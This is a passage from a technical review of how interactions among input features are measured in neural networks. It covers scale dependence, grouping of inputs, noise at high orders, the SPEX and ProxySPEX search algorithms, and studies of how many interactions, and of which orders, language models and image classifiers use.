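Probability rises most steeply around 50%, so the second word adds 0.46, compared with 0.22 for the first. This increase produces a positive interaction for each pair. The third word adds only 0.22, which produces a negative third-order interaction. That interaction is the largest of the seven effects in magnitude, even though the network has not changed.

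In *Interpretation of interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives an example with 1,000 simulated data points, where two variables interact significantly in their effect on y but not on log y.

The sign of an interaction can depend on the scale. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a study of lung cancer in which the risk was 21.7 times the normal level for smokers, 10.2 times for people exposed to asbestos and 43.1 times for people with both exposures. If the risks added, the combined figure would be 30.9, so the interaction is positive, at 12.2, though not statistically significant. If the risks multiplied, the combined figure would be 221, so the interaction on a logarithmic scale is negative, at −1.6. The study was meant to inform policy,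 for which the additive scale is the useful one. On that scale, the data suggest that quitting smoking prevents about as many cancers per thousand people with asbestos exposure as without it.

Rescaling the output with an increasing function can't remove an interaction that reverses the direction of a variable's effect, because such a function doesn't change whether a variable raises or lowers the score. For example, masking "fails" reverses the effect of "never" in both probability and log odds. But Berrington de González and Cox warn against counting only reversals, which are rare, and against choosing a scale that removes interactions but has no clear meaning.

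Log odds are a sensible default for a two-class network because its last layer usually adds up evidence before converting the sum to a probability. The choice is less obvious with more classes, because the log odds of one class also depend on the raw scores of all the others and so can contain interactions that the raw score of that class does not.

### Grouping the inputs

Suppose a model's score rises by 1 only if six particular tokens are all present. If each token is a variable, this is one interaction of order six. If the tokens are grouped into two phrases of three, the score rises only if both phrases are present, so the order is two. With three phrases of two tokens the order is three, and with all six tokens in one phrase there is no interaction.

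The dividend of a set of phrases is the sum of the dividends of all token sets that include at least one token from each of those phrases and none from any other. Merging variables can therefore lower the order of an interaction but never raise it. Effects can also cancel in the sum. If "never fails" counts as one variable in the film review, its effect is −2 − 3 + 7 = 2. The phrase then has a mildly positive effect, and the +7 interaction, the strongest in the sentence, no longer appears separately.

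Leaving variables out of the analysis has a similar effect. With "impress" always present, the interaction between "never" and "fails" was 7, of which 5 came from the three-way interaction with "impress". Anyone who studied only "never" and "fails" would report all 7 as second-order.

These choices matter because exact calculations are feasible only for a few variables. Zhang and colleagues select ten words or phrases from a prompt by hand, and a phrase may contain several tokens. For photographs, they divide an early layer of the network into 25 blocks, use the ten with the highest average activity, and leave the other 15 in place. They therefore cannot observe an order above ten, whatever the network does with the rest of the image. Kang and colleagues use words as variables for film reviews but sentences for a question-answering task, so a third-order interaction involves three words for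 the reviews and three sentences for the question-answering task.

Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, use even fewer variables at a time. They divide an image into quadrants, compute Shapley values for the four parts from 16 runs of the model, and subdivide only the quadrants that matter. This is efficient when any one region containing the object is enough for a positive answer. But a four-part division can't reveal an interaction above fourth order, and the measured order depends on the position of the grid. A tumor inside one quadrant produces a first-order effect, but a tumor that crosses a boundary produces a second-order interaction if the model needs both halves.

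Merging also affects tabular data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that race received a lower average Shapley value after researchers merged its categories, for instance into "white" and "rest". They trained a new classifier on each version of the data, so part of the change may come from the models rather than the measurement.

### Noise

A dividend of order k adds and subtracts 2^k scores. If every score contains an independent error with variance σ², the errors don't cancel on average, and their variances add up:

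noise variance of a dividend of order k = 2^k σ²

The typical error of a dividend of order k is 2^(k/2) σ. Ten inputs have C(10,k) sets of size k, each with its own dividend, so the total strength of the spurious interactions at order k is proportional to C(10,k) · 2^(k/2).

| Order k | Number of sets | Typical error of each, in σ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 2 | 45 | 2.0 | 90 |
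| 4 | 210 | 4.0 | 840 |
| 5 | 252 | 5.7 | 1,426 |
| 6 | 210 | 8.0 | 1,680 |
| 7 | 120 | 11.3 | 1,358 |
| 8 | 45 | 16.0 | 720 |
| 10 | 1 | 32.0 | 32 |

The total peaks at order six, and orders five to seven make up two-thirds of it. Computing dividends from random numbers would therefore yield mostly medium-order interactions, the pattern researchers also see in untrained networks.

A network without random components always gives the same score for the same masked input, so "noise" here mostly means reactions to accidental details, such as texture or the edge of a masked patch. Similar masked inputs probably share some of these errors, which then partly cancel in the alternating sum. The formula is therefore a benchmark rather than a measurement. However, *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) supports it with an experiment in which researchers added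 random noise to the inputs of trained networks and found that the variance of the interactions grew roughly exponentially with their order. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) points out that real effects also tend to shrink as order increases, so a search among higher orders is increasingly likely to select spurious effects.

A fixed threshold for salient interactions gives little protection against noise at high orders. Suppose the full and fully masked scores differ by 6, the threshold is 2% of that difference, or 0.12, and each score has an error of 0.01. The typical error in a pair's dividend is then 0.02, so a spurious pair would need an error six times that size to pass. At order six the typical error is 0.08, and about 28 of the 210 dividends would pass by chance.

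Zhang and colleagues reduce the effect of noise by adding a tolerance to the minimization that picks a short list of AND and OR effects. The scores predicted from the list may differ from the measured scores by up to 2% of the average difference between the full and fully masked scores. This removes much of the noise, along with some small real effects. Zhou and colleagues use a similar tolerance for KataGo. Their tolerance is 0.38, which is 1% of the average size of the strongest interactions before fitting, so those interactions averaged 38 units of log odds. A log odds of 5 means a winning chance above 99%, so these interactions must largely have cancelled one another.

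Fourier coefficients don't amplify noise, because each is an average over all 2ⁿ scores and has a noise variance of σ²/2ⁿ, whatever its order. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier basis partly for this reason, after noise had made an earlier algorithm based on dividends fail. With ten inputs, spurious coefficients are still most numerous at order five, because more sets have five inputs (252) than any other number.

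Protein researchers have publicly disputed how the choice of baseline affects measured interaction order. Studies of how mutations act in combination often use one reference sequence as the baseline for every variant. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, argued that this practice had turned measurement noise into widespread high-order interactions, and that their reference-free method showed a much simpler relationship between sequence and function. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, replied that the new method was mathematically equivalent to the least-squares fits in many of the original studies, and that only the interpretation of the coefficients differed.

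The equivalence holds for neural networks too. Products of up to k variables can express exactly the same functions as parities of up to k variables, so the best least-squares fit up to order k is equally good in either basis.

### What a study has to report

For its orders to be interpretable, a study needs to report how well the best fit at each maximum order reproduces the masked scores, which masks the researchers used to test that fit, and what choices produced the scores. The table lists the choices Zhang and colleagues made for language models, with a check for each that other researchers could run.

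| Choice | Zhang and colleagues | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | One fixed baseline embedding for every masked token | Repeat with a second baseline |
| Output scale | Log odds of the predicted next token | Repeat with the raw score, and look for reversed effects |
| Variables | Ten hand-picked words or phrases, with the rest left in place | Split or merge phrases, and report the tokens in each |
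| Noise | A tolerance and a salience threshold of 2% of the average score difference | Shuffle the scores among the masks and compare the resulting orders |

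## Finding interactions among hundreds of inputs

A researcher can run the model on every masked version of a ten-word sentence. But computing all the dividends of a text with n words takes 2ⁿ runs. At a thousand runs per second, 20 words would take 17 minutes, and 100 words would take about three billion times the age of the universe.

Computing every dividend up to order d takes one run for each nonempty set of up to d inputs, plus one run with every input masked. With n inputs, the number of runs grows roughly as n^d.

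| Inputs | Runs for all dividends | Sets of up to 2 | Sets of up to 3 | Sets of up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 55 | 175 | 637 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 210 | 1,350 | 21,699 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 5,050 | 166,750 | 79,375,495 |

Most of this computation is needed because we don't know in advance which words interact. Checking one particular set of five words takes only 32 runs of the model, however long the text is, but a text of 100 words has about 75 million such sets.

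Studies that compute dividends usually avoid the problem by using few variables. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which tracks interactions during language model fine-tuning, selects a few important words in each text, and the computation takes 30 to 50 seconds per text. Regression methods such as Faith-Shap can work from a sample of masks, but they still have to estimate a coefficient for every candidate set.

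### How SPEX identifies a set without listing candidates

SPEX, the algorithm by Kang and colleagues, treats the value function as a sum of parity terms and assumes only a few are large. The term for a set S adds F(S) to the score if an even number of the inputs in S are in place, and subtracts F(S) if the number is odd.

A function of seven inputs might have only three terms: 4 for {3}, 3 for {2,5} and 2 for {1,4,6}. Finding them by brute force takes 128 runs. SPEX instead starts with a small family of masks. This family could contain one mask that hides every input and another that leaves only inputs 2 and 3 unmasked. Their scores would be 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 and −4 − 3 + 2 = −5.

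Half the sum of these scores is 2, which goes in the even bin and keeps the terms that are equal under both masks. Half the difference is 7, which goes in the odd bin and keeps the terms that change sign. Each coefficient falls into one of these bins, and coefficients in the same bin add up. {1,4,6} is alone in the even bin, while {3} and {2,5} collide in the odd bin, where 4 + 3 = 7. A different family, in which one mask hides every input and the other leaves only inputs 3 and 7 in place, has scores of 9 and 1, so its even bin holds 5 and its odd bin holds 4.

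The bins give the sizes of coefficients but not the sets they belong to. To identify the sets, SPEX repeats each family with some inputs flipped, which means restoring an input if it was masked and masking it if it wasn't. Flipping an input reverses the sign of every term whose set contains it. For instance, flipping input 1 gives the first family scores of 5 and −9, so its even bin changes from 2 to −2.

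| Input flipped | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {2,3} family, even bin | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| {2,3} family, odd bin | 7 | 7 | 1 | −1 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| {3,7} family, even bin | 5 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| {3,7} family, odd bin | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the top row, the size is always 2 and the sign changes for inputs 1, 4 and 6, so the bin holds one coefficient of 2 for {1,4,6}. The bottom row gives a coefficient of 4 for {3}. The sizes in the two middle rows vary, which indicates a collision.

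Subtraction can now resolve the collisions. Removing the known term for {3} from the second row leaves 3, 3, −3, 3, 3, −3, 3, 3, which gives a coefficient of 3 for {2,5}. Engineers call this exchange of results between bins message passing, and SPEX repeats it until no new sets appear. The example takes 19 different runs instead of 128.

Flipping inputs one at a time would take too much computation with 1,000 inputs, so SPEX flips groups. If each bin held a single input numbered from 1 to 7, three groups would be enough: {4,5,6,7}, {2,3,6,7} and {1,3,5,7}. Writing 1 for each group that changes the sign and 0 for each that doesn't gives the input's number in binary. Input 3 is 011, so its sign changes for the last two groups but not the first. However, the pair {1,2} produces the same signs as input 3, so identifying sets of two or more inputs requires more groups.

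Kang and colleagues take their groups from BCH codes, a family of error-correcting codes for digital messages. These codes let a receiver use a small number of parity checks to find which bits of a long message are wrong. In SPEX, the inputs in the unknown set correspond to the wrong bits. Identifying up to t of n inputs takes roughly t log₂ n groups.

In their main tests, Kang and colleagues used three families of 256 masks and set t to 5. A text of 100 words then needs 40 groups. Including the unflipped masks, this makes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 runs. A text of 1,000 words needs 43,008 runs, only 37% more.

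### Tests on reviews and questions

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. A DistilBERT model classified 160 film reviews. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and 100 from DROP, which require counting, adding or sorting facts in a paragraph. The inputs were sentences for HotpotQA and words for the other two tasks. For both sets of questions, the score measured how likely the model was to produce its original answer.

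The table gives faithfulness as R², the share of the variation in the scores that each fit reproduces on random masks. A fit "up to pairs" includes each input individually and every pair of inputs.

| Task and input length | SPEX | Single inputs | Up to pairs | Up to triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 | – |
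| Reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | – | – |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 | – |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | – | – |

SPEX reproduced the scores better than single inputs did at every length, so interactions matter in these tasks. Some of the sets it found also make sense to a human reader. For each HotpotQA question, people had marked the sentences needed to answer it, at most three. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest third-order interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

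But SPEX also missed interactions of low order. For questions with 16–31 sentences, the fit that lists every triple had a faithfulness of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX. The number of coefficients SPEX recovered fell from about 370 in the shortest reviews to 82 in the longest, even though the longest have far more words that could matter. This is probably because the number of bins stayed the same while the number of terms to separate grew.

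### What a limit of five inputs hides

Kang and colleagues chose t = 5 because most of the sets had fewer than five inputs. The decoder can't return a set of more than five inputs, however large its coefficient, because each input in a set uses up one of the five errors the code can correct. This makes t a strict bound on the order, although they describe it as approximate.

The limit also puts sets of four or five inputs at a disadvantage. Small coefficients in the same bin act as noise and can reverse some of the signs, and each wrong sign uses up a correction, as each input in the set does. Kang and colleagues prove that basic decoding succeeds if the size of the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. With t = 5, it can therefore tolerate four wrong signs for a single input, three for a pair and none for a set of five. They also use a decoder that tries several likely sign patterns,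 which reduces this disadvantage but doesn't raise the limit.

A list of interactions from SPEX is therefore not evidence that orders above five are rare. The faithfulness scores are more informative: because the variances of parity terms add up, the variance SPEX leaves unexplained is an upper limit on the contribution of orders above five. This limit is below 1% for the shortest reviews. For DROP it is between 33% and 52%, which gives almost no information about high orders, since some of the unexplained variance may come from pairs and triples that SPEX missed.

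Fits that include every set up to a given order don't have this problem. For HotpotQA questions with 8–15 sentences, R² was 0.38 with single sentences and rose to 0.63 when pairs were added, 0.77 with triples and 0.84 with sets of four. Sets of five or more sentences probably account for most of the remaining 16% of the variance. For reviews of 8–15 words, R² reached 1.00 with sets of up to four words.

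Even an R² near 1 doesn't rule out a high-order AND, because random masks rarely keep all its inputs. An AND of ten words that adds 3 to the log odds could decide the classification of the intact review, yet it adds less than 0.01 to the variance across masks.

### ProxySPEX and nested interactions

SPEX needs tens of thousands of runs per text, which takes a lot of compute with a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by using a pattern in the interactions that SPEX recovers. When a high-order term is large, the terms for its subsets are usually large too.

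ProxySPEX starts with random masks that keep each input with probability 1/2. It fits gradient-boosted trees to predict the model's score from the mask. A decision tree splits the masks by whether they keep a given input, splits each group again by another input, and predicts one score for each final group. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the remaining errors of the earlier trees.

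The trees stand in for the network, and ProxySPEX can compute their Fourier coefficients exactly without running the network again. At each split, half the sum of the two branches gives the terms that don't involve the splitting input, and half the difference gives those that do. A tree that predicts 1 when inputs 1 and 2 are both in place, and 0 otherwise, has coefficients of 1/4 for the empty set, −1/4 for {1}, −1/4 for {2} and 1/4 for {1,2}. ProxySPEX keeps the largest coefficients and refits them to the original scores if that improves the predictions.

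Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of much longer lists. They tested this on reviews of 256–512 words and on captioned images with 60–85 patches and words. ProxySPEX needed about ten times fewer model runs than SPEX to reach the same faithfulness. Fitting the trees takes time, so total time fell less, about threefold for reviews and fivefold for images.

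ProxySPEX also works when the variables are training examples rather than parts of a text or an image. Butler and colleagues applied it to 50,000 training images, using scores from 300,000 networks, each trained on a random half of the images. They found groups of near-duplicate images that helped less together than their separate effects would suggest.

To measure nesting, Butler and colleagues took the sets of inputs with the largest coefficients and removed one input at a time from each. On average, more than 80% of the resulting subsets also had coefficients among the largest. Small sets make this figure easier to reach. Removing the only input from a single-input set leaves the empty set, whose coefficient is the average score and is usually large. The calculation also counts the empty set as fully nested. If half of the top 200 sets have at most one input, an average of only 60% across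 the other half is enough to bring the overall average to 80%.

A stricter measure counts only sets that can be built up one input at a time, with every intermediate set also among the top coefficients. Nearly 100% of the top sets met this condition, so almost all the larger sets must have met it, not just the single inputs. But Butler and colleagues measured nesting on coefficients that SPEX had recovered, so the result applies only to sets of up to five inputs.

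### Interactions with no lower-order trace

Decision trees are good at finding nested interactions because they choose splits greedily, each time picking the input that most improves the predictions right away. If input 1 has an effect of its own, the tree splits on it, and the interaction of inputs 1 and 2 then shows up as a difference in input 2's effect between the two branches.

When the score depends on parity, a greedy procedure has no basis for choosing its first split. Suppose the score is +1 when an even number of five particular inputs are in place and −1 otherwise. The average score is zero whether or not any given input is in place. Even after splits on four of the five, each group contains equal numbers of +1 and −1. Only the fifth split improves the predictions, so the procedure would have to choose the first four by luck.

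Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness with an artificial function made of ten random parity terms, each over five inputs, with no lower-order terms. The boosted trees reproduced it poorly. SPEX doesn't rely on nesting and can in principle recover such a term, but its basic decoder can't tolerate any wrong signs when the set has five inputs.

An AND leaves lower-order traces, but they become fainter as its order rises. With 100 inputs, the largest budget in Butler and colleagues' comparison is about 5,300 masks, and only about five of those would keep ten particular inputs in place. The trees would have to learn the interaction from those five masks' scores. ProxySPEX can therefore miss high-order interactions either because they aren't nested or because the masks rarely activate them.

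The measurements suggest that nesting may be common in language models' interactions, but researchers can't test this with a search that depends on nesting. A fairer test would be to add known high-order interactions to a network's scores and record how many of each order the search recovers.

### Newer estimators based on trees

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, also fit boosted trees but compute interaction indices directly from the leaves. This avoids the Fourier step, whose computation can grow as 4^depth. Their method, ProxySHAP, had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets with up to 1,776 inputs. Many of the models it explained were boosted trees, which may favor a tree-based method, but its errors were also lower on neural networks.

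ProxySHAP can also correct the trees' mistakes. The network's interactions equal the trees' interactions plus the interactions in the trees' errors, so the method estimates the interactions in the errors from the same runs and adds them. For Shapley interactions of order k among n inputs, the variance of this correction can grow as n^(k−1) divided by the number of runs. With 100 inputs, n^(k−1) is 100 for pairs, 10,000 for triples and 100 million for order five. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of runs is far above n^(k−1).

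Without the correction, tree depth limits the interaction order. A set can have a non-zero interaction only if all its inputs occur on one path from the top of a tree to a leaf. For large problems, Thies and colleagues obtained their best estimates of pairwise interactions with 2,000 trees of depth three, which makes every interaction of order four or above exactly zero. Shallow trees are sensible for estimating pairs from few runs, but a study of order that used them would find no high-order interactions in any network.

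ProxySHAP's choice of masks is more favorable to high-order interactions. It normally chooses how many inputs to keep, with every number from none to all equally likely, and then picks that many inputs at random. On average, one mask in 11 keeps all of any ten particular inputs, compared with one in 1,024 if each input were kept with probability 1/2.

Some new methods use interactions only to estimate the effects of single inputs. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a parity term over an even number of inputs doesn't affect Shapley values. Its method fits only odd-order terms, which it selects with ProxySPEX. It had the best average rank among 11 methods on eight tasks with 14 to 101 inputs. Unlike the trees alone, it approaches the exact Shapley values as the number of runs approaches 2ⁿ. But it discards all pairs and sets of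 four, so it can't be used to measure order.

### Exact methods for special models

Some models have a structure that makes sampling unnecessary. Tensor networks, for example, store a huge table of numbers as a product of small tables. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) shows that when the small tables form a chain, exact Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time. The same holds for decision trees and some simple recurrent networks.

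Exact Shapley values are harder to compute for general neural networks. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Marzouk and colleagues studied networks whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. They found that the computation becomes tractable if the width of the layers is fixed, but stays hard if only the number of layers is fixed. This result is of little use for modern language models, whose layers are thousands of units wide.

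Heidari and colleagues instead fit a tensor network to the model's behavior near one input and compute the interactions of the fit exactly. In the three-variable example used to compare the indices, the Shapley interaction of x₁ and x₂ was the average of 1 + 4p, where p is the probability that x₃ is present. Because this expression is linear, its values at two settings of p determine the average. With n variables, the expression is a polynomial in p, and an interaction of order k takes 2^k(n − k + 1) evaluations of the fitted network. For a set of five among 100 inputs, that is 3,072 evaluations, which take milliseconds because they don't involve the original model. There are 75 million such sets, so a researcher still has to choose which ones to evaluate.

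The method assumes that a compact tensor network can match the model closely. As with noise, errors in the fit matter most at high orders, because an interaction of order k can be off by 2^k ε if each score is off by up to ε. Heidari and colleagues compared the results with exact values for a small neural network trained on diabetes data. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match in direction and 0 for no relation. The average was 0.99 for single features, 0.64 for pairs and 0.14 for triples. KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method, reached only 0.18 for triples with 1,000 runs, although 1,024 runs are enough to compute every interaction of ten features exactly.

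## Which orders trained networks use

When an input has about ten variables, researchers can score every masked version of it and compute every interaction, including high-order ones that a search could miss. Most direct measurements of order in trained networks use inputs of this size, and most come from Quanshi Zhang's group. They consistently show that a few dozen interactions reproduce almost all of a network's masked scores, but they give much less information about how many variables those interactions involve.

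### A few dozen interactions per input

Zhang and colleagues made the broadest measurements. They tested four image classifiers on 1,000 photographs, language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 100 sentences, and PointNet, which classifies three-dimensional shapes made of points, on 100 motorbikes. Each photograph or sentence had ten variables, and each motorbike had nine parts, such as the seat and the front wheel. Ten variables have 1,024 subsets, and each subset can have an AND effect and an OR effect, so each photograph or sentence had about 2,000 possible effects. On average, between 10.2 and 79.1 effects per input were salient, depending on the model.

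Zhang and colleagues then kept only the 100 strongest effects for each input and used them to predict the scores of all its masked versions. The predictions had an average R² of 0.997.

Earlier studies found similar numbers. Li and Zhang counted about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input in smaller networks trained on tables, images and shapes (*Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, 2023). Ren, Gao and colleagues used 1,000 sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset and found averages of 29 for OPT-1.3B, 51 for LLaMA-7B and 30 for Aquila-7B. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because both studies used a salience threshold of 5% of the strongest interaction, while Zhang and colleagues use 2% of the average score difference.

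Algebra guarantees that the full set of effects can match any scores exactly, so an exact match alone is not a finding about trained networks. Some sparsity is also guaranteed, because the search for the shortest list has about 2,000 effects with which to match 1,024 scores. Even random scores can therefore be matched with at most 1,024 non-zero effects. A list of 10 to 79 effects is far shorter, so this degree of sparsity is a real finding about trained networks.

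But a short list can contain interactions of any order. Ten words that contribute independently produce ten interactions of order one, while an alarm that needs ten closed switches produces a single interaction of order ten. Also, 638 of the 1,023 nonempty subsets of ten variables have more than four members, so 79 salient interactions spread evenly over the subsets would include about 49 above order four.

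### What the sparsity proofs assume about order

Ren, Gao and colleagues proved that a network has few salient interactions if it meets three conditions, one of which is that all interactions above some order M are zero. They justify this condition with the example of an AND of 100 variables, which would vanish if any one variable were masked. They argue that such a pattern is usually overfitted, meaning that it fits accidents of the training data. This may be true, but the proof assumes that high-order interactions are absent, so it can't be evidence for their absence. In their experiments, M was nine and there were ten inputs, so the condition excluded only the interaction of all ten.

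The other two conditions concern the average score over all masks that keep the same number of inputs. This average has to rise as more inputs are kept, which it did for 85% to 90% of the sentences. It also can't fall too steeply as inputs are masked. When masking leaves a fraction f of the inputs, the average, measured from the fully masked score, must be at least f^p times its value before that masking. The measured values of p were about 0.9 to 1.5. For the three language models, the proof then allows an average of 184 to 293 salient interactions, several times more than the actual counts.

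Zhang and colleagues removed the limit on order in their 2026 proof. They keep the condition that the average score rises, and add a smoothness condition: the average gain from one more input can differ from the previous gain by at most C/n, where n is the number of inputs and C is a constant. The number of salient interactions is then at most

M/(ηε)

Here M is the smallest total that the net effects of the different orders can have and still reproduce the average scores, not an order as before. The number η is the share of the interactions' absolute strength that remains after positive and negative effects of the same order cancel, and ε is the salience threshold. The absolute strengths therefore add up to M/η, and at most M/(ηε) of them can exceed ε.

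The bound depends on η, which Zhang and colleagues measured but did not derive from the two conditions. η averaged 0.376 in language models, where it was above 0.1 for 97% of inputs, and 0.247 in image classifiers, where it was above 0.1 for 87%. If the full score is scaled to 1, M can't be much below 1, because the effects have to add up to the score. With ε at 0.02, the bound is then at least about 130 interactions when η is 0.376, and at least about 500 when η is 0.1. A network with severe cancellation could meet both conditions and still have a very long list of interactions.

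The smoothness condition excludes some high-order behavior. If the whole score came from a single AND of k inputs out of ten, C would be at least k(k − 1)/9. This minimum is 0.2 for a pair, 2.2 for five inputs and 10 for all ten.

However, high-order interactions that cancel have no effect on the averages. Suppose each of ten words adds 0.1 to a score, one group of six words adds another 0.5 when all six are present, and a different group of six subtracts 0.5 when all six are present. However many words are kept, the two groups cancel on average, so the average score rises in a straight line and meets both conditions perfectly. Half of the total strength is still at order six, even though there are only twelve interactions and η is 0.5, which means less cancellation than in the average language model.

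### Strength at each order

The studies of ten-variable inputs mostly plot the distribution of orders without stating each order's share of the total effect. Zhang and colleagues plot the summed strength at each order and describe interactions of orders eight to ten in language models as extremely sparse. Ren, Gao and colleagues plot the strengths of individual interactions in three language models, and the high-order ones are usually close to zero. Their combined strength could still be large, because ten variables form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one. If order-five interactions were on average 25 times weaker than single-word effects, the two orders would have about the same total strength.

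Some plots show no concentration at low orders. *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (2024) reports that language models given only a question used interactions of all orders. The study included GPT-3.5-Turbo.

The summed plots also combine AND and OR effects, even though someone checking a model's decision would probably find an OR of six words much easier to follow than an AND of six.

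*The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (2022) describes a way to summarize interactions without listing them. The mean dimension is the average interaction order, weighted by each interaction's contribution to the output variance. In the three-variable function used to compare the indices, first-, second- and third-order terms account for 75%, 20% and 5% of the variance, so the mean dimension is 0.75 + 2 × 0.20 + 3 × 0.05 = 1.3.

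When each input is kept with probability 1/2, random masks are enough to estimate the mean dimension. Each input contributes one quarter of the average squared change in the score when that input alone is masked. The mean dimension is the sum of these contributions divided by the variance of the score. For the same function, this gives (4.125 + 1.625 + 1)/5.1875, which is again 1.3. The calculation works for long inputs, but an average can hide high orders that account for little of the variance. If 99% of the variance is first-order and 1% is tenth-order, the mean dimension is only 1.09.

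### Whether the interactions transfer

Li and Zhang argued that if interactions have meaning for the network, rather than being just a mathematical transformation of the scores, they should recur in other inputs and other networks. For each category of input, they listed the sets of variables that were most often salient. Lists of 30 to 100 sets usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient interactions in individual inputs. When they compared two networks trained for the same task, between 50% and 95% of one network's salient interactions were also salient in the other, and the strongest interactions transferred best. For randomly chosen sets, the figure was usually below 5%.

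Zhang and colleagues repeated the test across inputs with larger networks. A list of 100 interactions covered 83.0% of the salient ones in photographs of people with glasses and 68.7% in photographs of motorbikes. With nine variables there are about 1,000 possible effects, so a random list of 100 would have covered about 10%. These tests need inputs with matching parts, such as noses or front wheels. Two sentences usually have no matching parts, so for language models the evidence comes from comparing different models on the same sentence.

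Transfer is good evidence that the lists are not mostly noise, but weaker evidence that a network computes in units of ANDs and ORs. A fixed formula computes dividends from the masked scores, so two networks with similar scores under the same masks must have similar dividends. Their Fourier coefficients would also be similar, although these can have quite different orders from the dividends. Zhang and colleagues accept that AND and OR interactions are not the only possible representation and are not fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

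The split between AND and OR effects is also less stable than the transfer results suggest. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) searched for the shortest list twice, using the same BERT language model and sentences but different starting values. Only 21% of the 100 strongest interactions were the same in both runs.

They describe the two results as different local minima. But the sum of absolute effects is a convex function of the adjustable numbers, so every local minimum is also a global one. Either the two lists were equally short or at least one run stopped too early. Either way, the orders in a published list could depend on the starting values, and the 21% figure doesn't show by how much.

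Chen and colleagues respond by fitting several networks together. For each set of variables, the main penalty applies only to the strongest effect among the networks, so once one network has an interaction, adding it to the others increases the total penalty only slightly. This produced more shared interactions, partly because the penalty favors them. Zhang and colleagues follow this work to extract interactions shared by pairs of language models, and also found that sharing was highest at orders one and two.

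### Interactions that language models share

In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of models from families including Qwen, LLaMA, DeepSeek and Gemma. They used 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia, treating ten words in each prompt as variables. Both models in a pair had to predict the same next token, and an interaction counted as shared if it was salient in both with the same sign. In one interaction, "strong" and "spatial" together raised the score of "variation" as the next word by 0.87.

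The models shared between 2 and 22 interactions per prompt, while 58 to 78 were specific to one model. The shared interactions were individually stronger and mostly positive. The model-specific ones included more high-order interactions, as a plot in the paper shows, and their positive and negative effects largely cancelled out. Lou and colleagues conclude that shared interactions represent simple, reliable patterns and that the others behave like noise.

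Part of this difference would appear by chance. There are only ten possible single-word effects, since AND and OR are the same for one word, but 504 possible effects of order five. Suppose each model has eight salient single-word effects and 20 salient effects of order five, chosen at random. Ignoring signs, two models would share an average of 6.4 of their eight single-word effects (80%) but only 0.8 of their 20 order-five effects (4%). A fair test of convergence would therefore compare the shared interactions with random sets of the same order, whereas Li and Zhang's random comparison mixed all the orders.

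The cancellation is consistent with noise, but simple rules such as a majority vote can produce it too.

Lou and colleagues attribute 61% to 77% of the prediction score to shared interactions in newer models, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B, and a smaller percentage in older models, such as BERT-large and Falcon-7B. The calculation adds up the effects in each group before taking absolute values, so a group looks small when its effects cancel. For example, if the shared effects add up to +3 and the others are +10 and −9, the shared part is 3/(3 + 1) = 75%, even though the other effects have more than six times its total strength. The percentage reasonably describes the score on the intact prompt, but masking part of the prompt might remove the −9 and leave the +10, and the interactions specific to one model would then dominate.

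### Small changes to the prompt

A reliable interaction should also persist when the formatting changes but the meaning doesn't. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 50 open language models with multiple-choice questions. It used five templates that differed slightly, for example in capitalization or separators, and treated the words of the question and the answer options as variables.

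In one example, a model had to choose which of four animals does not lay eggs: chickens, dogs, frogs or turtles. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template changed its choice from dogs to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the fourth-order interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. The fourth-order interaction contains the words needed to answer the question, so its instability alone is not a reason to treat it as noise.

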